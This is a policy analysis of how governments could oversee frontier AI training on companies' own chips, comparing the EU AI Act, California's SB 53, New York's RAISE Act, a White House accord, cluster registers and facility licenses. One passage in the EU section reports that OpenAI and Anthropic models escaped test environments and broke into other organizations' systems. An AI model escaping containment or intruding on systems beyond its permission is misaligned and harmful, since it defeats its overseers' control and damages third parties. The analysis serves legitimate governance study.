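### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal work?

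Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It is an open question whether the Act covers a model during this period. This matters for in-house training because a company that owns its hardware may have no reason to tell outsiders that the model exists.

The AI Act's text gives companies a good argument for exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) quotes the Commission describing the Act as "not applicable to any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before that point.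 But the paper warns that the exemptions fit research practice badly and leave researchers unsure of their obligations.

Pistillo thinks the Act reaches further than this. Developers usually build a model into a tool, such as a coding agent, before giving it to their staff. Under Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, a model should count as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On Pistillo's reading, an American developer could owe the Commission the full set of duties for an unreleased model once its staff in Paris started using it.

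He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover some internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but exempt those built on the most powerful general-purpose ones.

The argument about internal tools has a weakness that Pistillo partly acknowledges. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override one. Recital 97 also excludes a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an internal research assistant fits this description. The Commission could reply that an assistant that helps build the company's next commercial model is essential to the product. The exclusion would more naturally apply to, for example, a model that sorts a company's own invoices.

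A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo expects it to be narrow, drawing on the EU's rules on chemicals, which treat small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on products. A small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the fault, would probably qualify. A run on 100,000 chips to produce the next version of a commercial model would not, because it is too large and its purpose is commercial.

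Even Pistillo's reading would not cover every training run from the start, because a model that nobody uses yet is neither on the market nor in service. Coverage could still begin before training ends, because developers try out unfinished versions. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training. The duty to notify the Commission is hard to reconcile with the research exemption, because notice can fall due in the middle of a run, when the exemption seems to apply. The most sensible solution is to require notice for a model that the company intends to release in the EU, which would leave out a model intended only for use elsewhere.

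The Commission may soon have to take a position. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Her list did not include an inventory of computing hardware.

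Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, because both happened during testing. The Commission might answer that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, although neither company meant its tests to reach the real world. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over what a company does with a model before release, whether on its own chips or someone else's.

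### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law covers only developers and leaves out SB 1047's customer checks for computing clusters. It has applied since January 2026.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Google, Meta and SpaceX all earn far more than that. A company doesn't have to tell the state merely because it has started a training run. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model.

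California law covers unreleased models more clearly than EU law does. A large developer must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use of" its frontier models, according to the text Pistillo quotes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

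The state could thus learn that Google was worried about an unreleased model, but not which cluster Google had trained it on or even how many operations the training had taken. The summaries cover the risks of using a model, so a developer may have nothing to send about a model still in training that its staff don't yet use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a training run.

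New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have less time to report incidents than in California, generally 72 hours, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

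New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Large developers will have to file a statement there giving their main owners and contacts. This resembles a cloud provider's identity check, but developers file it directly with the government, so they can't avoid it by owning their chips. As with those checks, these details will be of limited use for companies as well known as Google. The statement doesn't have to list the developer's clusters.

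The revenue limit leaves a gap in both states. A startup with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could buy its own chips and train a model above the threshold. It would be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries about internal use. If it never released the model, the state might learn of it only through a serious incident or a whistleblower.

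### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The signatories include all three large developers that train mainly on their own chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign.

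The accord calls for companies to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during both training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

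These controls apply during training, so they cover unreleased models from an earlier stage than SB 53's summaries do. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a notice to the government or a list of clusters. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it formalizes industry self-regulation and refers vaguely to future laws.

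The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord for in-house training, because no cloud provider is there to contradict the developer. An auditor with access to a cluster's usage logs could notice a run that the company had left out of its records. However, the accord doesn't guarantee that access, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. According to Mascellino, the signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, which could eventually cover what an auditor may see.

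### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | When the authority learns | Do unreleased models count? | Does the authority learn which cluster? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Model above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 operations per second | During training or earlier | Yes | It learns where large clusters are, but may have to ask which one a run used | Revoked January 2025 |
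| Commerce proposal of September 2024 | Same figures, with a faster network | Every quarter, up to six months ahead | Yes | Probably, through follow-up questions | Not finalized |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | Disputed | Only if it asks | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
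| California's SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Regular summaries on internal use; a public report at release; incidents within 15 days | Yes, for risks from internal use | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but incidents within 72 hours | Yes, for risks from internal use | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
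| White House accord | Training or deploying frontier models | No reports to government | Yes | No | Voluntary |

### Do duties on developers make duties on clusters unnecessary?

Duties on developers work better than duties on clusters for learning about the dangers of a particular model. The developer has the test results and knows what safeguards it has built, and a list of data centers doesn't include that information. Developer duties also avoid the legal puzzles of customer identification, such as whether a leasing company is a cloud provider or whether an AI division can be its parent's customer.

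However, these laws depend heavily on the developer's honesty. Each applies above a threshold of training operations, which the developer counts. If Google told the Commission about one large run and omitted another, the Commission would have neither a list of Google's clusters nor suppliers' invoices to check the notice against.

Even a simple count of chips would help officials check the training runs a company reports. At 40% of their peak speed, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. If DeepMind reported training runs totaling 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, they would account for a tenth of that capacity. This would prove nothing by itself, since the rest might well have gone to experiments and to answering users' questions. But an official who knew the chip count could ask for a breakdown and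 compare the answer with the site's power use. Under the laws now in force, the official would have to rely on an outside estimate at first or ask the company for the chip count as well.

Cluster reports would also help the government find developers it has never heard of. A startup below the revenue limit, or a company training a model purely for its own use, may have almost no obligations under California or EU law until something goes wrong. A reporting duty on whoever possesses the hardware would apply to such a company as soon as it had a large enough cluster, before it had trained anything.

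The developer laws are even less useful for stopping a run. None of them expressly gives an official the power to order a halt. A government with that power under another law would still need to know where the run was happening before it could send an inspector or cut the electricity, and none of the laws in force routinely provides an address.

Governments therefore have reason to want both sorts of report. Biden's order called for both, and Commerce estimated the combined burden on industry at 5,000 hours a year.

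## What would a cluster register or a facility license require?

Governments could extend oversight to companies that train on their own hardware in three main ways. The lightest would treat a company's use of its own chips like a cloud customer's use of rented chips. A cluster register would require owners to tell the government about every large cluster, even before anyone had trained a model on it. The heaviest option, a facility license, would require permission to build or run a large AI data center. American senators and several research and campaign groups have drafted parts of a register or a license, but the drafts leave out information and powers that a government would need.

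### Treating a company as its own customer

Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its computing as internal or failing to name itself as a customer. They use the term "compute providers" instead of "cloud companies" to include companies like Meta, which supply computing power mainly to themselves.

To extend the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to in-house computing, lawmakers would have to make at least three changes. They would have to count anyone who runs enough chips as a provider, even if they don't sell access to them, count the provider's own divisions as customers, and apply the rule to Americans. Egan and Heim thought that covering in-house computing would probably require new legal authority, and they would have covered only companies with enough capacity to exceed the scheme's threshold.

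The useful part would be the company's report on its own training runs. Lawmakers would need to decide when an internal project becomes reportable, since no contract marks its start. They could set a threshold in chip-hours and count all the work that goes into one model together, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by splitting a run into smaller projects.

This would be the smallest change to the existing design, but it covers the use of chips, not their possession. A company could own an enormous cluster for months without reporting anything if it had no plans for a large enough training run. All the information would also come from the company being checked.

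### What a register would record

A register would start with the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up so much space and power.

The simplest proposal for a register is in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December. Under section 8(a), anyone who owned a large enough set of machines in one place would have had to report the facility's location and the owner's name to a new office in the Commerce Department. This duty would have applied whether or not the owner rented the machines out, so it would have covered Google's and Meta's own clusters. An owner who failed to report could have been fined up to $1 million a day. The bill never became law, and AGORA's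 entry on the act (2024) lists it as defunct.

An owner's name is useful for a Meta data center but might reveal little about one of Anthropic's new sites. Because the bill defined a data center as a set of machines, the company that leases Anthropic its chips would probably have had to report, but it would not have had to mention Anthropic.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include a much more detailed register in their draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI substantially smarter than humans to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The treaty would begin with the United States and China, and an international technical body would carry it out.

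Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to give this body a list of its clusters. The list would include the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could write off working chips and use them elsewhere.

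Governments would file these lists, so each country would first need a way to get the information from private owners. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, is mostly about halting construction, but it would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish a quarterly report on every AI data center. The reports would cover energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and "all financial vehicles involved in the operation". That last item could reveal the leasing companies behind a site like Anthropic's. But the list reflects environmental and labor concerns, and it doesn't include the number of chips.

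The table compares what the three drafts would put on record.

| Information | 2024 Senate bill | 2026 moratorium bill | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Financial vehicles involved in the site's operation | Not listed |
| Operator | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| User | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Location | Yes | Not listed, though reports cover each site | Yes |
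| Chips | Not listed | Not listed | Type, number and serial numbers |
| Network | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Power | Not listed | Energy use | Not in the register, but inspectors could measure it |
| Updates | No set schedule | Every quarter | At least every 90 days |
| Who sees it | A Commerce Department office | The public | The treaty's technical body |

None of the drafts would require anyone to report who uses the machines. This omission matters little when one company owns, runs and uses a cluster, but companies can easily split those roles among several firms. A better register would require the operator, which knows what equipment is installed, to register the cluster and name its owner and main users. The owner should share responsibility for registration so that it can't leave the duty to an obscure contractor.

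Quarterly updates would be frequent enough to track construction but not training. A company with 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Officials would therefore also need prompt notice of major changes, such as a new main user or a large delivery of chips.

Even a complete list of clusters wouldn't show how much their owners used them. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that whoever holds the hardware should also report the total computation it performs. Developers would separately register every training run above 10^25 operations in a government database. Officials could then compare a company's registered runs with its reported chip use, not just its chip capacity.

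### What a license would add

Under a license, the owner would have to report a cluster and also get approval before building the site or switching on the machines, and it could lose that approval later. In the United States, this would almost certainly require an act of Congress, because the powers that the Commerce Department used in 2024 to collect reports on models and clusters didn't let it approve or stop anything.

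Sanders's bill comes close to requiring a license, but it begins with a moratorium. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and let affected communities approve or reject new sites. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect data centers and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill treats connected sites under common ownership or control as one data center, so a company couldn't avoid the restrictions by dividing a campus among its subsidiaries.

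Under the bill, companies could keep training in-house on the clusters they already had, which is an obvious weakness. The later approvals might also do little about dangerous training, since communities would probably decide based on electricity bills, water and noise, and the federal review would cover products shortly before release.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose comes much closer to a license for training, although they don't use the word. Private companies could keep their data centers, but Article VII would require continuous checks on the facilities. These could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare the jobs they ran, and inspectors could repeat some of those jobs to verify the declarations. If inspectors couldn't be confident that a cluster was following the rules,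 the operator would have to turn it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

Article IV would also require approval for individual training runs. A developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed, and could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved the run in writing. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. This process would cover only fairly small runs, because the treaty would ban any run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, with narrow exceptions. A government that wanted to supervise frontier training without ending it could use the same kinds of inspection with a much higher limit.

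Some American industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present.

Aguirre would enforce the rules through the chips. In a large cluster, the hardware would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on how the chips were being used. Keep the Future Human describes a version in which the developer needs new permission after a fixed amount of training. This would give officials roughly the same control over a company's own cluster that a cloud provider has over a rented one.

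That technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could resist secret tampering by a capable government, though weaker versions might take only months. Adding the controls to existing chips could take a year or two, if officials already knew where the chips were. A license introduced soon would therefore have to rely mostly on site visits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that industry and government first build one "fully verifiable data center". This would be a sensible way to learn which checks work before requiring them everywhere.

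According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a licensing system has to set rules, prevent violations, and check compliance. The paper compares this to taxation, in which a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for cheating. By the same logic, officials who could refuse a license but never inspected the site would be relying on the owner's honesty.

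A government could also license the developer instead of the facility. ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, proposes this. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) present *A Narrow Path* as its comprehensive proposal, which calls for independent national regulators, a licensing system, and proof that a model is safe before anyone deploys it. In a brief for governments, ControlAI says these regulators should license frontier developers above certain compute thresholds to ensure that their models are safe "before, during, and after development".

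A developer license would apply to a company wherever it trained, including on rented chips, while a facility license would apply to a site, whoever used it. A developer license might be enough to set safety rules for a company with its own cluster, but officials would still need access to the site to check whether the company followed them.

A license could also be voluntary. *Compute in America* (Datta, 2025) proposes "special compute zones" in which companies that meet AI security standards would get faster energy permits. A government could add a chip inventory or a power meter to those standards. Companies short of electricity might well agree, but a company that already had enough power would have little reason to take part.

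### One cluster, from purchase to training run

A hypothetical American developer orders 200,000 H100s for a building it owns in Texas and plans a 60-day training run of about 4 × 10^26 operations. In this example, the register has all the features suggested above, and the license requires approval before construction and again before operation.

When the company orders its chips, the government learns nothing from a rule that treats internal use as a service. A register may not help at that stage either, unless chip sellers also have to report. Romney's bill would have required sellers to identify their foreign buyers and where those buyers would use the chips, but it had no such requirement for American buyers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose checking who buys computing hardware and where chips go after a sale. Officials would learn about this company's cluster from those checks months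 before it was running.

Under a license requirement, the government could refuse permission before the company had spent billions of dollars. It could also forbid the chip seller to deliver to an unlicensed site.

The register becomes useful when the company installs its machines. Officials would learn the address, the number of chips, the network layout and the power supply. They could tell that the cluster was large enough for a frontier training run, and they could compare the chip count with the site's electricity use. The cluster would need about 280 megawatts, so its electricity use would look too high if the company registered only 50,000 chips. But the register wouldn't let officials stop the company from switching the machines on. With a license, inspectors could count the chips and test the power meter before the machines were switched on.

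The company would have to report its training run under the internal-use rule. If lawmakers kept the 15-day deadline from the 2024 proposal, the report might not arrive until the run had passed 10^26 operations, so lawmakers would need to require advance notice. The register alone would add nothing at this stage, because it would list the cluster but not the run. The license could require the company to describe the run beforehand and let inspectors compare that description with the usage logs.

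On day 30, the company's tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Neither the internal-use rule nor the register would necessarily require the company to tell anyone. If officials found out and had the legal power to stop the run, they could use the register to see where to send an inspector and which other large clusters the company could use to continue the run from a copy of the saved weights.

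If a facility needed a license, officials could suspend its permission to train and have inspectors confirm that the run had ended. They might not have to close the whole site or cut off its electricity. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could have the company install slower network cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but let the company keep serving customers.

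A facility license would be less useful once the model was finished. The company could run it on far fewer chips than training required, possibly at a site too small to need a license. Romney's bill would have allowed the Commerce Department to prohibit deployment of a dangerous model, but it defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer, so the company could have kept using the model internally.

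### Cost and delay

A register would be cheap. Owners of large clusters already know how many chips they have and how much power they use, and Commerce expected even its broader 2024 reporting rule to take little of their time. The government's costs would also be modest. Romney's bill authorized $50 million for an office that would have tested models as well as kept the list of data centers.

Licensing could be far more expensive, mainly because of delays. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the Texas company's chips would have cost about $6.3 billion. If the company planned to use them for five years, a 90-day wait would waste about $310 million of their value. Officials could avoid much of this loss by reviewing the application during construction, but they would still need a firm deadline for the final inspection.

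A license could also give opponents another decision to challenge in court. Datta says the main obstacle to very large American clusters is permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits, and cites a power line that took a decade to get approved. His proposal for faster permits suggests a fair exchange, in which a company accepts closer oversight of its training in return for quicker decisions on its energy supply.

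IFP objects more strongly to broad bans on data centers, which it says would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. This is a good argument against a moratorium, but a license limited to very large training clusters would not affect most data centers.

### Moving abroad

A company that disliked an American license could build in another country. It can already send its own chips to Norway without an export license. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists the risk of companies moving to places with weaker rules among the main reasons for governments to cooperate, and finds strong benefits in cooperating on compute providers. Heim and colleagues likewise say that the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

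In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centers, even though they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They argue that developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centers. They add that restricting AI only in the United States would weaken the country economically and militarily.

Sanders's bill tries to prevent relocation by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those it would require of the United States. Those laws would have to cover jobs and wealth sharing as well as safety, so few allies would be likely to qualify soon. The ban might keep American companies from moving their new chips abroad, but it would also cut off foreign companies that aren't involved in frontier training. A narrower rule could exempt countries that let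 inspectors into their largest clusters.

The risk of relocation is a much weaker objection to a register than to a license, because a company is unlikely to move a multibillion-dollar data center to avoid filing a form every three months. The United States could also require American companies to list the clusters they control abroad, which would remove most of the incentive to move.

### The advantage to large companies

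A moratorium would favor companies such as Google that already have plenty of chips and could keep training on them. A startup couldn't build its own cluster, so it would have to rent from Google or another established owner.

Licensing could have a similar effect if the application required a large legal staff, or if officials trusted familiar companies more than new ones. IFP warns against creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies, and against rules that disadvantage developers who are more cautious.

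Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, because the proposals would apply to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A register with a high threshold would also have a limited effect, but a license lets officials keep a competitor out of the market, even one that can easily afford to apply.

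Clear procedures would reduce this danger. For reviews of finished models, Romney's bill set a 90-day deadline, required officials to explain a refusal, and let the developer ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. A facility license could have the same protections, and published criteria that don't depend on a company's age.

If lawmakers extended customer-identification rules only to rentals by Americans, the change would add to the advantage of owning a cluster. A register that covered both owned and rented clusters would reduce that advantage.

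### A list of targets

A detailed register could help a foreign intelligence service decide which clusters to attack or infiltrate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Their proposed treaty would also gather chips into fewer sites, partly because those sites would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, but that would make them easier for an enemy to disable too.

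Keeping the locations of the very largest clusters secret would achieve little, because their size and power use make them hard to hide and newspapers report on many of them. A spy would gain more from the details that a useful register would add, such as the number of chips, the network layout and the names of the users. These could reveal how fast a developer was expanding or which equipment failures would do the most damage.

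The government could separate this information by sensitivity. The central register might hold only each site's location, responsible companies and total computing power, while serial numbers and network diagrams stayed at the site for inspectors to examine. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly kept the exchange of site coordinates and diagrams in a classified agreement. Their own draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access by foreign inspectors at especially sensitive data centers.

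Romney's bill left these questions to the new Commerce office, which would have had to write procedures to protect proprietary and sensitive information. Sanders's bill would put its reports on a public website. That may be reasonable for water use and noise, but energy-use figures could help outsiders estimate how many chips a site has.

Remote shutdown would create a greater risk than the list. Unlike an inspector with a key to one building, a hacker who took control of the system that issues permissions could halt many clusters at once, including ones that hospitals or banks depended on.

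## How large a cluster should count, and could one go unreported?

A cluster register or a facility license needs a minimum size, and existing rules and proposals set it anywhere from 16 Nvidia H100s to about 100,000. For a government that wants to watch frontier training, about 10,000 is a reasonable starting point. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than a year, and intelligence services could probably find it without the owner's help. Smaller clusters are much harder to find. But a company like Google could hide a training run even at a well-known site by leaving part of the site out of its report.

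### Four thresholds in one unit

The thresholds are hard to compare because they use different units. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses H100-equivalents, the November 2026 export rule uses total processing performance (TPP), and Biden's 2023 order used operations per second. In June 2026, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a House bill on environmental reporting that would cover AI data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

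An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so an H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The score is about the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip is twice as fast but each operation counts half as much. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a similar conversion, equating 790 million TPP, a country quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Dividing 790 million by 15,824 gives about 49,900.

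Megawatts are harder to convert. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling can need about as much again, so the table allows 1,400 watts per chip. It assumes that each cluster trains at 40% of its peak speed:

seconds needed = operations in the run ÷ (number of H100s × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4)

For example, 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s, which would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years, to reach 10^26 operations. The last column gives the time for a much smaller run of 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered close to the frontier in 2025.

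| Source | Threshold | Conversion | H100s | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 4 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | None needed | 16 | 500 years | 20 years |
| Export rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | About 760 | 10.6 years | 5 months |
| Beyer and Barragán's bill | 50 megawatts | 50,000,000 watts ÷ 1,400 | About 36,000 | 82 days | 3 days |
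| Biden's 2023 order | 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) | About 101,000 | 29 days | 28 hours |

The first three clusters would need half as long in 8-bit arithmetic. The times in the last row would stay the same, because that row is for a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, which would take only about 51,000 H100s at that precision.

### Why the thresholds are so far apart

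Scher and colleagues chose a very low threshold because they want to ban training above 10^24 operations. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach that total. They also wanted a threshold that hobbyists wouldn't exceed by accident, and few individuals can spend $500,000 on chips. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, so a register with this threshold would include many universities and small companies whose work is far smaller than frontier training.

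The export rule's threshold is much lower than Biden's 10^26 operations, which fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's aim of keeping Chinese companies from training or running advanced models that could help with weapons or spying. Some of these models need fewer than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company with 760 H100s would need a decade to reach that number, but it could train something on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in five months.

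The 12 million TPP threshold also applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to companies from the listed countries, not to the data center's size. A site with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without crossing it.

Biden's threshold excluded some clusters capable of a frontier run. A company with 50,000 H100s, training in 16-bit arithmetic, would have been at half the limit but could have reached 10^26 operations in two months. About 8,000 H100s could do it in a year. A developer might not want to wait that long, since its chips and methods would be aging, but a register meant to cover every plausible 10^26-operation run would need a threshold of about 8,000 H100s.

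### Better algorithms and better chips

A threshold can become outdated even if nobody tries to evade it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues say this progress is rapid, and two models from 2025 support that claim. DeepSeek-R1 used about a 25th of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, used about a 20th.

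Suppose better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute. A government that had set its threshold at 100,000 H100s would have to lower it to 12,500 to catch that developer.

As chips get faster, a company needs fewer of them to reach 10^20 operations per second, so a threshold based on speed gradually covers more companies. With a threshold based on electricity, companies can run more computing without reaching it, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,090 watts each. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 46,000 H100s instead of 36,000.

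Number formats can also distort the count, since a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do twice as many operations on the same chips. TPP corrects for this. For training runs, Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by changing formats.

### Training after the initial run

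Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, in a stage called post-training. For example, a developer may have the model attempt many programming problems, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to favor what worked. Producing the attempts can take a lot of compute, but the links between machines don't need to be as fast as in initial training. A rule that counted only the initial run, or only the operations used to adjust weights, would miss much of this compute.

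California's SB 53 partly addresses the problem by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in the example above. They leave out methods that don't change the model's weights, such as better prompts.

A company can also skip the initial training run by starting with someone else's model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit post-training of existing models to 10^23 operations, a tenth of their limit for new ones. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could do that many operations in four days, and 16 could do it in six months.

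A cluster register couldn't realistically catch all post-training, because a threshold low enough to do so would also cover thousands of ordinary users. It is better suited to the largest projects. Rules on developers can cover the rest, since they apply to the finished model whether the compute went into the initial training run or later work.

### Training spread over several sites

A threshold for a single site could miss a developer that splits training across several sites. Training is easier when the chips are close together, but a developer can also give each site a copy of the model, let the sites work separately, and combine their results less often. This is usually somewhat less efficient, though a large company can reduce the loss by building fast links between its own data centers.

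Biden's order counted only machines in a single data center, and the Commerce Department's September 2024 draft dropped that condition. The November 2026 export rule goes further by adding up the computing power in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The links can be purely digital, so the buildings don't have to be on the same campus.

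The definition fits a distributed training run fairly well, because the sites share the work and keep copies of the same weights. An operator might argue that the sites don't "balance workloads" if each has a fixed task, but the bureau could reasonably reply that they are working as one system on one model.

The test may cover too much because big cloud companies routinely move work and copy data among their data centers, so a company's worldwide network could count as one linked site. For the export rule, counting linked sites together mainly prevents an operator from staying under the threshold by spreading Chinese customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve those customers from the rest, and encourages companies to comment on how the bureau adds sites together.

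A domestic register could use the same link test to decide whether a company has to register, but the company should still list every site separately. If Google registered its entire network as a single cluster, officials would learn only that Google was above the threshold, which they already know.

Some rules identify connected machines by network speed instead. Scher and colleagues set a minimum of 25 gigabits per second between servers, faster than an internet connection outside a data center. Biden's order used 100, and Commerce's later draft used 300. A high minimum becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication, which lets them use links below the minimum. Scher and colleagues would also count chips in the same place, or on a network that lets them work together, even if the links are slower. Their limit of 1,280 gigabytes on a cluster's total memory also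 guards against spreading a run over many small groups of chips.

These tests all work less well when unrelated companies own the sites, because each company may see only its own part of the work. This is mostly a problem for rented compute. A company that trains on its own hardware owns all the sites and their connections, so it can hardly claim not to know that the sites are training the same model. Laws that count the total operations used to train a model, such as the EU AI Act and SB 53, also apply regardless of how many sites the developer used, as long as the developer counts honestly.

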